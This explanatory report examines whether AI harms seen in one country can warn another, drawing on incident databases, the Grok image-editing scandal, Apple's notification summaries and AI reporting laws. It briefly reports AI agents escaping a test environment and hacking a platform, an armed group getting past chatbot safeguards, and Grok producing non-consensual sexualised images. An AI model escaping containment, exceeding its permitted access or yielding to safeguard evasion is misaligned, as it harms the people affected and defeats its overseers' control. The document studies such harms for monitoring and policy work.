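# Using foreign AI deployments as early warning of harm at home

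## What a foreign warning is and what it would have to predict

AI systems seldom reach every country at once. A company launches a product in one market and sells it in others later, rival firms build similar products, and governments copy each other's ways of running public services. Harm can therefore be discovered in one country while people elsewhere still have time to act. A foreign warning is a report of such harm that people in a second country treat as evidence about their own future. The source country is where the harm first appeared, and the home country is where people want to know whether it will happen next.

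Suppose one country's health service puts an AI system on its night-time medical phone line. The system ranks callers by urgency, and those it ranks low wait until morning. After some months, doctors notice that it ranks heart attacks in women too low, and that several women have died. A second country has already signed a contract for the same system. That country's health ministry reads about the deaths and has to judge whether the same thing is likely to happen on its own phone line.

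Iradukunda (2026) argues in *Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety* that reports from Africa can act as an "early warning sign for other regions", because many of the models used there are used worldwide. The argument is plausible and includes examples, but whether such warnings are usually right is a separate question. Answering it requires defining what counts as a harm and what counts as a prediction.

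### Incidents, hazards and exposure

The most widely used definitions come from the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to actual harm. The harm may be to people's physical or mental health, to the running of critical infrastructure, to human rights and other legally protected rights, or to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident but has not, which includes near misses. On the phone line, a wrong ranking is an incident if it leads to a woman's death and a hazard if a nurse catches it in time.

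The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI harms, draws the line elsewhere and counts near harms as incidents too. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that nobody has settled whether a failure that keeps recurring is one incident or many. That choice can affect a count more than anything else. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched the database for chatbots that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 12 matching entries for 2025, which they estimated represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. For judging foreign warnings, the natural unit is the failure mode, a repeatable way of going wrong, such as "ranks women's heart attacks too low". The question is then whether the failure mode transfers, meaning that it recurs at home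 and does harm there.

A harm rate is the number of harms divided by exposure, which Mengesha and colleagues define as "the opportunity for harm to occur", such as calls to the phone line, miles driven or benefit decisions made. A raw count also depends on how widely people use the system and how readily anyone reports trouble, so a country with many reported harms may simply have many users and an active press. For this reason, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* that incident databases cannot measure risk by themselves. They make an exception for self-driving cars in California, where companies must report collisions and the state has figures for miles driven, so anyone can calculate harm per mile. Few other AI systems have comparable exposure data.

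### Three links between countries

A harm abroad bears on the home country only if something connects the two. There are three quite different things that might.

One link is the system itself. If both countries run the same product, the fault that killed people abroad is probably already in the home country's copy. The AI Incident Database calls the resulting repeats "variants", which *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) defines as incidents that involve the same system, the same causes and similar harms as an earlier one. A shared system is strong evidence that the home country has the fault, but weaker evidence that it will suffer the same harm. Home callers may describe their symptoms differently, or a nurse may review every low ranking. Iradukunda gives a real example: safeguards on language models tend to work less well in languages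 with little training data, many of them African. Every country that uses the model gets this weakness, but the misuse is likely to be most common where most speakers of those languages live. The link can also be lost if the vendor releases a new version before the home country switches the system on.

The home country may instead use a different system of the same type, from another vendor. The inference then depends on whether separately built systems tend to fail alike, and there is some evidence that language models do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models,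 even across companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasting. On 568 yes-or-no questions about future events, the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, though some answers may have leaked into the training data.

How impressive these figures are depends on what they are compared with. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, notes that two models which both pass easy questions and fail hard ones will agree more often than chance, even if nothing deeper connects them. That matters a good deal to someone studying why models are alike, but less to the health ministry, which would be right to worry about a rival product whether the two share training data or women's heart attacks are simply hard to recognise over the phone.

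A bigger problem for the ministry is that the 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong. To use a foreign failure as a warning, the ministry needs to know how likely the home system is to fail at all, given that the foreign one did. A wrong answer in a test also does not show that a system would cause a death. The evidence makes it reasonable to test a home system of the same type for the foreign fault, but not to expect the same harm.

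The remaining link is a shared administrative or commercial practice, which two countries may have without sharing any technology. For example, both health services might save on nurses by letting callers wait until morning on the system's word alone. The harm may then recur with quite different software, or with software that makes different mistakes, because the mistake led to a death when nobody checked the system's advice. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, recalls starting work on the AI Incident Database in 2018 because companies kept repeating the same mistakes in designing, developing and deploying AI. That is a founder's impression and no count supports it, but it describes this link well. A warning about a practice can still apply after many software updates, but it is harder to check because nobody can test an institution the way they can test a product.

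The links often occur together. Identifying which of them a given warning relies on still helps the home country decide whether to check the version number, test results for its own system, or its own rules and staffing.

### Three meanings of "predict"

"The harm abroad predicts harm at home" can mean that the harm will occur, that it will occur at a certain rate, or that it will occur by a certain time. A warning can be right in one of these senses and useless in the others.

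Here is an example using made-up numbers for the phone line. Suppose the source country's line took 4 million calls in a year and 40 callers came to harm, a harm rate of 10 per million calls. If that rate carries over unchanged, which is a large assumption, a home country that expects 200,000 calls a year should expect two harms a year. If the harms are independent events, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−rE), where r is the harm rate per call and E is the exposure in calls per year. With rE = 2, that chance is 86%, and the average wait for the first harm is six months. If the home country runs a pilot with only 20,000 calls a year, rE falls to 0.2, the chance of any harm in the first year falls to 18%, and the average wait grows to five years.

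The fault is the same in both cases. A first year without incidents in the pilot would be almost no evidence about whether the failure mode had transferred, and a ministry that took it as a sign of safety might learn otherwise only after expanding the service. A claim that a foreign harm "did not recur" should therefore include a figure for exposure.

Lead time is the time between learning of the harm abroad and its first occurrence at home, and a warning is useful only if the home country can act in that time. In public health, *Framework for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems for Early Detection of Outbreaks* (Buehler, Hopkins and colleagues, US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 2004) measures timeliness from people's exposure to a disease to the start of an intervention. It sets a milestone for every step between, because delay can occur at any of them. In the press-based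 records of self-driving-car incidents that Abraham and colleagues analysed, reports came on average 170 days after the event. With a delay that long, a home country that deploys the same system four months after the source country could easily have its first death before it learns of the first death abroad.

### Scoring warnings against outcomes

The first meaning, whether the harm occurs at all, is the easiest to score. Weather forecasters score forecasts of rain or no rain with a two-by-two table that sorts them by what was forecast and whether it rained. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research body, explains the table in its guide to checking forecasts. The same table works for foreign warnings as long as each has a deadline, such as "within three years", because a warning without one could never turn out wrong.

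Suppose an agency reviews 100 harms logged abroad and flags 30 as likely to recur at home. By the deadline, 20 of the 100 have recurred, including 15 of the 30 it had flagged.

| | Harm recurred at home | Harm did not recur | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning issued | 15 (hits) | 15 (false alarms) | 30 |
| No warning | 5 (misses) | 65 (correct negatives) | 70 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Sensitivity, which forecasters call the hit rate, is the share of harms occurring at home for which the agency had issued a warning (15 of 20, or 75%). Positive predictive value is the share of warnings that were followed by the harm (15 of 30, or 50%). The false alarm rate is the share of harms not recurring at home for which the agency had still issued a warning (15 of 80, or about 19%). It is easily confused with the false alarm ratio, CAWCR's term for the share of warnings that were not followed by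 the harm (15 of 30, or 50%). The same 15 mistakes give either 19% or 50% depending on the denominator, so anyone quoting a figure should state the denominator.

Accuracy is a poor measure of what the warnings add. The agency was right in 80 cases of 100, but an agency that never issued a warning would also have been right in 80. The warnings were still useful, because they caught 15 of the 20 harms that occurred at home, while picking 30 harms at random would have caught about 6.

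Positive predictive value also depends heavily on how often foreign harms recur. If p is the share that recur, s the sensitivity and f the false alarm rate, positive predictive value equals sp / (sp + f(1 − p)). If the agency is as skilled as before but only 40 harms in 1,000 recur, it catches 30 of the 40 and raises 180 false alarms among the other 960, so only one warning in seven comes true. Officials may well stop listening to the agency even though its judgment is no worse.

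The table overstates the agency's sensitivity because it contains only harms that somebody logged abroad. The OECD runs a monitor that collects AI incidents and hazards from the news, and its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* says that publicly reported events are probably only a subset of the total. If the home country also suffered 10 harms that nobody had first reported abroad, the agency would have warned of 15 harms out of 30, and its sensitivity would be 50%.

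### Warnings that prevent what they predict

All of this assumes that the home country does not act on the warning. But warnings are meant to prompt action, and if the action works, the harm never happens. The warning is then counted as a false alarm, the same as one that was wrong from the start.

Preventing harm can make a warning programme's scores look much worse. Suppose that, in the table above, ministries act on 10 of the 15 correct warnings and prevent the harm each time. Someone who looks only at outcomes now sees 5 hits and 25 apparent false alarms, so positive predictive value drops from 50% to 17%. Sensitivity also drops, to 5 of 10, because the prevented harms no longer count among the harms that occurred.

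McGregor and colleagues propose recording "issues" as well as incidents. An issue is a harm that has not yet occurred or been detected, and they treat it as notice that an incident is likely unless the people deploying AI systems act to prevent it. A foreign warning is best read the same way, as a claim about what will happen if nobody acts. A warning is then a false alarm, strictly speaking, only if the harm failed to occur for some reason other than action taken on the warning.

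When no harm follows a warning, it is hard to tell whether the warning was wrong or the response to it worked. An agency that always credits its own advice can never be shown wrong, so it needs some evidence that the harm was coming. Near misses at home are probably the best evidence. If the phone line keeps ranking women's heart attacks too low and the newly hired nurses keep catching the error, the fault did transfer and the nurses prevented the harm. Another country that had the same system and ignored the same warning offers a comparison, although countries that ignore warnings may differ in other ways. Some cases are less clear, because the vendor may fix the fault for all its customers after the first deaths, which spares the home country even if it did nothing.

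### Has anyone measured this?

As of December 2026, no published study seems to have recorded which AI harms seen in one country were expected to recur in another and then counted how many did. Nobody can say, even roughly, what the sensitivity or positive predictive value of foreign AI warnings is.

The closest work concerns products rather than countries. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) presents a tool that takes a description of a new AI product and ranks past incidents by relevance, using features such as the type of technology and the field of use. The study used 2,034 incidents and 10,443 products. In both of its tests, GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, judged whether the tool or a simple text-similarity search had chosen the more relevant incident. It preferred the tool's choice in 212 of 246 comparisons in the main test, and in 128 of 150 for products from the following twenty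 months. One of the researchers judged 50 of the comparisons and agreed with GPT-4o on 86%. The study did not check whether the products went on to cause similar harms, so it does not show that the tool can predict them.

The gap is less surprising given that Mengesha and colleagues find no validated methods for monitoring AI systems after deployment, within one country or across several, and Sidhu and colleagues list incident forecasting as an open problem. Incident data are also limited. McGregor had hoped that companies and governments would pool their incident records, but writes that after eight years this has not happened in the way he hoped, partly because a company's record of the harm its product caused may be used against it in a lawsuit.

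## Choosing which foreign deployments to watch

No agency can follow every AI system in every country, so it needs a list. The easiest way to start is with systems that are coming into use in its own country. A health ministry that has contracted for an AI phone line, for example, knows what it has bought and when the service opens. It can ask the vendor where else the product is running, which version those customers have and how many calls they take. The agency has to guess more about consumer products, because companies do not always announce where they will launch next. It then has to pick one or more source countries for each system on the list.

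### What makes a good source country

Harms come from use, so a country that adopted a system early may still have used it too little for harms to appear. In the invented phone-line example, 10 callers in every million came to harm. Suppose one country has run the system for two years as a pilot with 20,000 calls a year. Over those 40,000 calls, the expected number of harms is 0.4, and the chance that at least one caller has come to harm is 33%. Another country started six months ago but takes 4 million calls a year. It has already taken 2 million calls, with 20 expected harms, so it is the better one to watch.

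A foreign report is more relevant when it involves a vendor or model also used at home. It is also easier to use, because an agency with the same product can try to reproduce the failure on its own copy within days. Similarity between users matters too. If a model's safeguards are weak in a particular language, a small country where people speak that language can be more informative than a large one where they don't.

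The remaining criterion is whether harm becomes public, which depends on journalists, courts and reporting laws. This criterion often conflicts with the others. Suppose two countries use a system that harms 10 users in every million each year. Country A has 10 million users, but only 2% of harms there become public. Country B has 1 million users, and half of the harms become public. Each year, outsiders hear about two of the 100 harms in A and five of the 10 in B. On average, the first public report takes six months to appear in A and about ten weeks in B.

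A year without public reports is also weaker evidence of safety in A than in B. If harms become public independently of each other, A would have such a year 14% of the time even at this harm rate, compared with less than 1% for B. An agency that watched only A, because A was furthest ahead, could easily mistake a lack of reports for a lack of harm. This will happen wherever the same light rules both speed up launches and exempt operators from reporting. Agencies face this choice with robotaxis, since Wuhan and San Francisco both have large fleets but California legally requires operators to report collisions.

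When the criteria favor different countries, watching two is usually better than choosing one as a compromise. The harm will probably appear first in the country with the larger deployment, but the more open country is more likely to explain it. Someone at the agency needs to read the local press in both.

### How much time a warning leaves

A good source country is still no help if its warnings arrive too late. Usable lead time is the gap between the two launches, minus the time the harm takes to appear, to become public and to pass verification, minus the time the home country needs to respond:

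U = G − (A + P + V) − R

Here G is the gap between launches, A the time from the foreign launch to the first harm, P the time from that harm to a public report, V the time to verify the report, and R the time to respond.

In an invented case, the source country launches on day 0 and the home country on day 300. The first harm abroad occurs on day 60, a newspaper reports it on day 230, and the home agency has verified the report by day 260, leaving 40 days before the home launch. If the response takes 90 days because the ministry has to hire nurses to review low-ranked calls, U is −50, meaning the nurses start work 50 days after the phone line opens.

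The 170 days between harm and report may look pessimistic, but they are the average from Abraham and colleagues' self-driving-car records.

The warning still has some value when the result is negative, because the nurses will prevent harm from day 350 onwards. But the 50 days before that are unprotected, so avoiding harm during them depends on luck. If the first harm at home arrives at random, with the same average wait of 60 days, there is a 57% chance that it arrives in those 50 days.

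The ministry can do little about how long the harm takes to appear, but it can change most of the other terms:

| Change | Usable lead time |
|---|---|
| None | −50 days |
| Start responding at the public report, before verifying it | −20 days |
| Postpone the home launch by 50 days | 0 days |
| Prepare in advance, so that the response takes 30 days | 10 days |
| Learn of the harm 30 days after it happens, directly from the foreign regulator | 90 days |

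An agreement with the foreign regulator would save the most time, because waiting for a public report was the longest delay, but the ministry cannot make that change alone. It can prepare in advance without anyone else's permission, and a contract clause that lets it postpone the launch costs little if negotiated before signing.

G should be the gap between the source country's and the home country's release of whatever causes the harm, which may be an update. A chatbot might launch in the home country a year after the source country, then get a new feature in both at the same time. For harms caused by that feature, G is zero.

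### Staged and worldwide releases

A company that releases a product country by country gives later countries time to learn from earlier ones. Google did this with AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above its search results. It opened them to all users in the United States on 14 May 2024, and within about ten days people were sharing answers that recommended putting glue on pizza and eating rocks. On 30 May, Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, acknowledged the errors and described more than a dozen technical changes, including limits on the use of satire and user posts. Google extended the summaries to six more countries, including India, Japan and Brazil, on 15 August.

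The 93-day gap was long enough because anyone could see the faulty answers and post pictures of them. A harm that took 170 days to become public would have reached the six countries before the first report appeared. Most of the faulty answers were hazards rather than incidents, since few readers are likely to have followed advice such as eating a rock. The failures in English also only partly indicated what the summaries would get wrong in Japanese or Portuguese.

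Apple's AI summaries of phone notifications came closer to a real foreign warning. They reached iPhones in the United States in October 2024. On 21 November, an American user's summary of *New York Times* alerts read "Netanyahu arrested", when the International Criminal Court had only issued a warrant. The summaries launched in Britain three weeks later, on 11 December. Two days after the launch, the BBC complained that a summary of its own alerts had falsely reported that a murder suspect had shot himself. This kind of error had attracted little notice until it recurred in Britain.

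Apple switched the summaries off for news apps in January 2025. It had held back its AI features from iPhone users in the European Union over a dispute about competition law, and began releasing them there on 31 March. Those users got the corrected product without their regulators having to act on the fault.

A worldwide release removes this advantage. With G at zero, U is negative however quickly journalists and regulators work.

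### Grok's image editing, January 2026

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, the Elon Musk company that also owns the social network X. Its account on X replies publicly to users' requests. According to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*, on 29 December 2025 X began letting users alter photographs of real people. Many used the feature to make sexualised images of women, and some of children, which the account then posted publicly.

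Use rose sharply after 31 December, when Musk shared pictures of this kind, including one of himself. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between then and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. It estimates that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualised images of women. The research group AI Forensics counted about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour from Grok at the peak (cited in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026).

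The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which researches online abuse, estimated a higher total of just over 3 million. The group included men and children, and counted anyone in underwear or swimwear. Its estimate of more than 23,000 sexualised images of children is based on 101 found in a random sample of 20,000, so sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. The estimate does not show how many of these images meet the legal definition of child sexual abuse material. Neither total shows how many of the people pictured had consented.

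Governments began to respond within days. *Tracking Regulator Responses to the Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026) records most of the steps they took up to mid-January. The date of India's notice comes from News On AIR's *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issues notice to X* (2026). The last two dates come from Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026) and the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026).

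| Date in January 2026 | Who | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | India | Orders X to remove obscene content and report on its safeguards |
| 5 | United Kingdom | The regulator, Ofcom, demands an explanation by 9 January |
| 8 | European Union | The Commission orders X to keep all documents about Grok until the end of 2026 |
| 8 | X | Limits Grok's image-making on X to paying users |
| 10 | Indonesia | Blocks Grok |
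| 11 | Malaysia | Blocks Grok |
| 12 | United Kingdom | Ofcom opens a formal investigation |
| 14 | X | Announces that Grok will stop editing images of real people into revealing clothing |
| 23 | Malaysia | Lifts its block |
| 26 | European Union | The Commission opens a formal investigation |

The order in which countries acted depends on what counts as acting. India made the first formal demand in the table, on the same day Paris prosecutors confirmed a criminal inquiry. Indonesia was the first to cut off access. Ofcom had contacted X before either block but took another week to open a formal case. Grok had posted all 4.4 million images before any country blocked it.

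Better monitoring might have gained a few days. Australia's online safety regulator had been receiving complaints about such images since late 2025. It belongs to the Global Online Safety Regulators Network, whose members had already agreed to compare trends in user complaints across regions, according to the network's *Position Statement on Regulatory Coherence* (2024). The product's history also offered a clue to what users might do with photographs of real people, because xAI had added an image generator in 2025 with a mode for adult content (Ng and Tarigan, 2026, *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds*).

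How quickly the Southeast Asian governments acted is weak evidence of where the harm was worst. *Grok* (Trajano, 2026) attributes their speed partly to experience. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines (which announced its own ban on 15 January) had previously restricted websites over pornography, gambling and illegal sales, so they had the legal and technical means ready. Political incentives and concern for their reputations abroad also played a part. An agency that chose which countries to watch by who acted first would therefore partly be selecting for the ability to block websites.

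A government that acts quickly may also explain little. When Malaysia restored access, its regulator said that X had added further safeguards but did not specify them, according to The Sun Malaysia. Verfassungsblog's *Blocked Without Explanation* (2026) describes users in India who learned that the government had ordered X to block their posts but not why.

### Learning from each other's remedies

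The harm appeared everywhere at once, but the remedies came at different times, so a regulator still deciding what to do in late January could already see how several of them were working.

Removing images afterwards had achieved little. X told India that it had blocked about 3,500 items and deleted more than 600 accounts, which Indian officials found insufficient, according to *Regulators Are Going After Grok and X* (Jahangir, 2026). Those items broke Indian law, whereas the 1.8 million images came from users worldwide, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but the difference is so large that deletion can have dealt with only a small fraction of the problem. India had also demanded a report on the specific technical and organisational measures X had adopted for Grok, according to The Wire's *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology orders X to remove obscene content*.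 Such a report would be more useful to another regulator than the number of deletions.

X's own restrictions did more, but they had gaps. Charging for the feature cut the number of images significantly. After the second restriction, Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and that the limits did not cover Grok's separate app and website. A regulator reading this in January would have known to ask about the remaining images, the app and the website. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters investigation which found that, even after the announcement, Grok was still making sexualised images of people when users said that the subjects had not consented.

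X said it would stop such edits where they are illegal, according to IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026). Ofcom (2026) notes that British law does not require platforms to restrict what people in other countries see. Apple's correction reached later countries automatically, but a country without a law against such edits could not count on receiving X's. Regulators there may find it useful to learn which law abroad prompted X to switch the protection on. They could check this by running the same tests from several countries on the same day, using photographs of adult volunteers.

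It is harder to say whether the blocks worked. They brought X to meetings, and Malaysia restored access after 12 days. Indonesia later began restoring access based on a letter in which X promised stronger technical safeguards and limits on some features, and ANTARA's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions* quotes an official who threatened to reimpose the ban if X fell short. But X had introduced its first restriction before either block, and by 14 January so many governments were pressing it that the second restriction cannot be credited to any one of them. Trajano adds that bans may push users towards less regulated services.

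The European Union has since tried a broader remedy, a ban on AI systems that make intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). A day later, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU (*EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online*, 2026). One day is too short to judge the ban, so a country considering a similar one would do well to check again in six months.

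Comparisons like these depend on regulators sharing what they find, and it is unclear how much they do. An Ofcom spokesperson told Jahangir that cooperation was continuing but that national legal frameworks and limits on sharing information constrained it. None of the regulators Jahangir contacted would describe what they had exchanged. EDPB's *AI-generated imagery and protection of privacy* reports that 61 data protection authorities issued a joint statement on AI-generated imagery in February, but agreeing on principles is easier than sharing evidence from an open case.

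When an AI system is released worldwide at once, regulators can prevent harm only before the launch. EU law requires the largest platforms to assess any new function that could critically change their risks, and to send the assessment to the Commission before deploying the function. The Commission is investigating, among other things, whether X did this for Grok. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok, and that one of them had rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. The Commission had not reached a decision ten months after opening its investigation.

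## Where reports of foreign harm come from and what they miss

Most reports of AI harm abroad begin as news stories, which three public databases collect. Courts and regulators add fewer cases, often in more detail. Some laws now require companies to tell the authorities when their systems cause harm. An agency in another country can read the news stories the day they appear, but it may never see the companies' reports.

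### Databases built from news stories

The AI Incident Database and AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) both accept reports from anyone, and reviewers check each report before it goes online. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, compared the two in May 2024, when AIAAIC had 905 entries and the AI Incident Database had 657. Four named people had submitted about half of the entries in the AI Incident Database. By October 2025, that database held 1,200 incidents, according to Abraham and colleagues. Such growth partly reflects how much time a few contributors have.

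The AIAAIC database listed the country and sector of each case, which the AI Incident Database did not, but the AI Incident Database named the people harmed. Someone looking for harm to patients in Japan would have needed both. AIAAIC also includes controversies in which nobody clearly came to harm, such as journals publishing papers with AI-written introductions. It gave its data on harms only to premium members.

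The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor took no submissions from the public at the time of that comparison. It is by far the largest source on some subjects. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen et al., 2026) covers 1,331 incidents involving children, of which 1,143 came from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. The researchers removed duplicates, so the smaller databases may also hold some of the cases credited to the OECD. Even so, an agency relying on either smaller database would probably have missed most of the cases. The OECD monitor also gives a full date for each event, while AIAAIC gives only the year, which is too imprecise to calculate lead time.

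The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* sets out 29 criteria for describing an incident, so that records are easier to compare. Countries can adapt the criteria to their own laws. If a source country and a home country both filled in the same fields, the home agency could search foreign cases for its own vendor or type of system. But the framework is voluntary, and a record based on a news story would still lack any facts the story left out.

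An agency should also be careful about treating a database and a newspaper as independent sources. Abraham and colleagues describe an early 2026 post on the AI Incident Database's blog that called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model". Four days later, *The Guardian* reported this claim as the finding of a study. The post and the article rested on the same news reports, so counting them as two pieces of evidence would count those reports twice.

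### Courts and regulators

Court filings can contain facts that no journalist had, such as a company's internal messages. The AI Litigation Database follows AI cases from complaint to verdict. Complaints are more useful than verdicts for early warning because they come first, but they give only one side's account. A verdict may take years, and if the parties settle, a court may never establish what went wrong.

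Regulators' notices carry more authority, and they can come quickly when the harm is easy to see. India sent its order to X four days after Grok began letting users edit photographs. When the harm is less visible, a regulator has to investigate before it publishes anything. An agency in another country that waits for the decision may get a better explanation of the failure, but it loses the time the investigation took.

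### Testing press reports against compulsory ones

California's collision reports for self-driving cars offer a rare way to check how well press reports track harm. Companies must file them with the state within ten days, whether or not a journalist notices the crash. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database, month by month, from January 2019 to February 2025. The database had zero to four incidents a month, while the state received up to 22 reports a month.

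The researchers first calculated the correlation between the two monthly counts. It was 0.123, on a scale where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means the counts always rise and fall in proportion. A
 straight-line relationship with one count therefore accounts for about 1.5% of the variation in the other. Late reporting does not explain the mismatch. When the researchers shifted the database's count by up to six months in either direction, the best correlation was 0.199, at a lag of two months, and chance alone could easily have produced it.

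They then sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", once using the database and once using the state's records. The two labels matched in 15.3% of months. Unrelated labels would also match occasionally, in this case 9.7% of the time, so the researchers used Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

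A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Some disagreement was unavoidable, because the database had no incidents at all in 54% of the months, while the state received at least one report in every month. But even in months when the database did have incidents, the labels matched only about a third of the time. (The study counts 85 overlapping months although its dates span 74, so the exact figures deserve some caution.)

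Press coverage can rise while harm falls, as happened with the robotaxi company Cruise. One of its cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023, and the company paused its operations. Its collisions fell almost to zero, but the number of incidents in the database rose slightly over the following months because the story drew so much coverage. A foreign agency that counted news stories could have concluded that the danger was growing after Cruise had already taken its cars off the road.

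The comparison is less informative about serious harm, because the state's records include minor bumps that few newspapers would cover and the study did not measure what share of the serious collisions reached the press. An agency can still learn from press reports that a failure is possible and what it looks like, but the number of reports is a poor guide to how often it happens. Reading the reports closely may also show when a new company entered the market. The researchers could see this for Waymo and Cruise, although they already knew the history.

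### How late the reports are

The delays in these records average 170 days, but the model that Abraham and colleagues fitted to them implies a median of about 17 days. A minority of very late reports raises the average. Under the same model, roughly one report in five takes longer than 170 days. Some of the late reports may be follow-up articles about crashes that were already known, since the study had 565 reports on 75 incidents.

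In the invented phone-line case, a newspaper took 170 days to report the first harm, and the ministry's response came 50 days too late. If the report had taken 17 days, the ministry would have had 103 days to spare. But a crash on a public street is much easier to notice than a patient whom a phone line ranked too low, so the ministry would be unwise to count on a 17-day delay.

Delays also differ between kinds of harm. For deepfakes since 2021, the median delay in the AI Incident Database is one day. An agency would do better to estimate the delay separately for each harm it watches, and to plan for late reports as well as typical ones.

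### Countries and languages that go missing

Nearly a fifth of the world's people live in Africa, but between February 2020 and July 2026 African countries accounted for only about 1.3% of incidents in the OECD monitor and 4.2% of those in the AI Incident Database. Lower use of AI probably explains part of the gap. Iradukunda attributes much of it to weak monitoring, because databases that rely on public reports cannot record harms that never become public. Most African entries concern deepfakes, scams and other harms that people encounter in public. A faulty decision inside a hospital or a welfare office is much less likely to appear.

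The databases also have gaps outside Africa. In the May 2024 data, the United States accounted for 46.9% of AIAAIC's entries, China for 5.9% and India for 2.3%. The eight news sites that had supplied the most reports to the AI Incident Database all publish mainly in English, with *The Guardian* well ahead of the rest. The database's editors do scan regional sources, including African news outlets and fact-checkers, but they could easily miss a harm that only a local paper covers in a language they do not read.

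Iradukunda's main example of how Africa could warn other regions is a July 2026 report on Boko Haram, an armed group active around Lake Chad. The group had bypassed the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other chatbots to get help planning attacks, designing and troubleshooting weapons, and hiding its activities. The same chatbots are available almost everywhere, and Boko Haram has ties to international terrorist networks whose members share techniques. Islamic State's branch in Somalia, for instance, experimented with commercial drones and passed what it learned to other branches. Iradukunda also notes that many speakers of African languages live elsewhere, so people outside Africa can exploit weak safeguards in those languages too.

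The weakness exists wherever people use the same model, but an attack also requires an armed group with the people and equipment to carry it out. Neither example is an AI harm that occurred first in Africa and later elsewhere.

Missing reports also distort any measure of how well foreign harms predict harms at home. If a failure first injures people in Nigeria and nobody records it, a later case in Britain will look like the first.

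### Who is legally required to report

Compulsory reports could fill some of these gaps, but the AI laws that require them cover few companies. The European Union's AI Act has two main reporting duties. Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Article 73 applies to providers of "high-risk" systems, which include software for ranking emergency patients, so it could cover deaths involving a phone line like the one in the example.

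In the United States, individual states impose the duties. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) sets out the deadlines in California, New York and Illinois, which all apply to developers of the most advanced models.

| Law | Deadline for reporting | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | "Without undue delay" | Has applied since 2 August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Original start date was 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed the main rules for high-risk systems |
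| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 72 hours | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |

Because of the postponement, Article 73 may produce few reports for some time. The state laws may not produce many either, because all three use essentially the same narrow definition of a critical safety incident. Fischer and Presta find that none of the recent cases in which AI agents broke out of their permitted limits has clearly met that definition. A phone line that ranks heart attacks too low would be even less likely to meet it.

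The EU's definition of a serious incident is uncertain too. In 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the hack, but the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Yet it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the hack, because the hack did not kill or injure anyone or disrupt critical infrastructure. The European Commission's guidance treats cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it is not binding.

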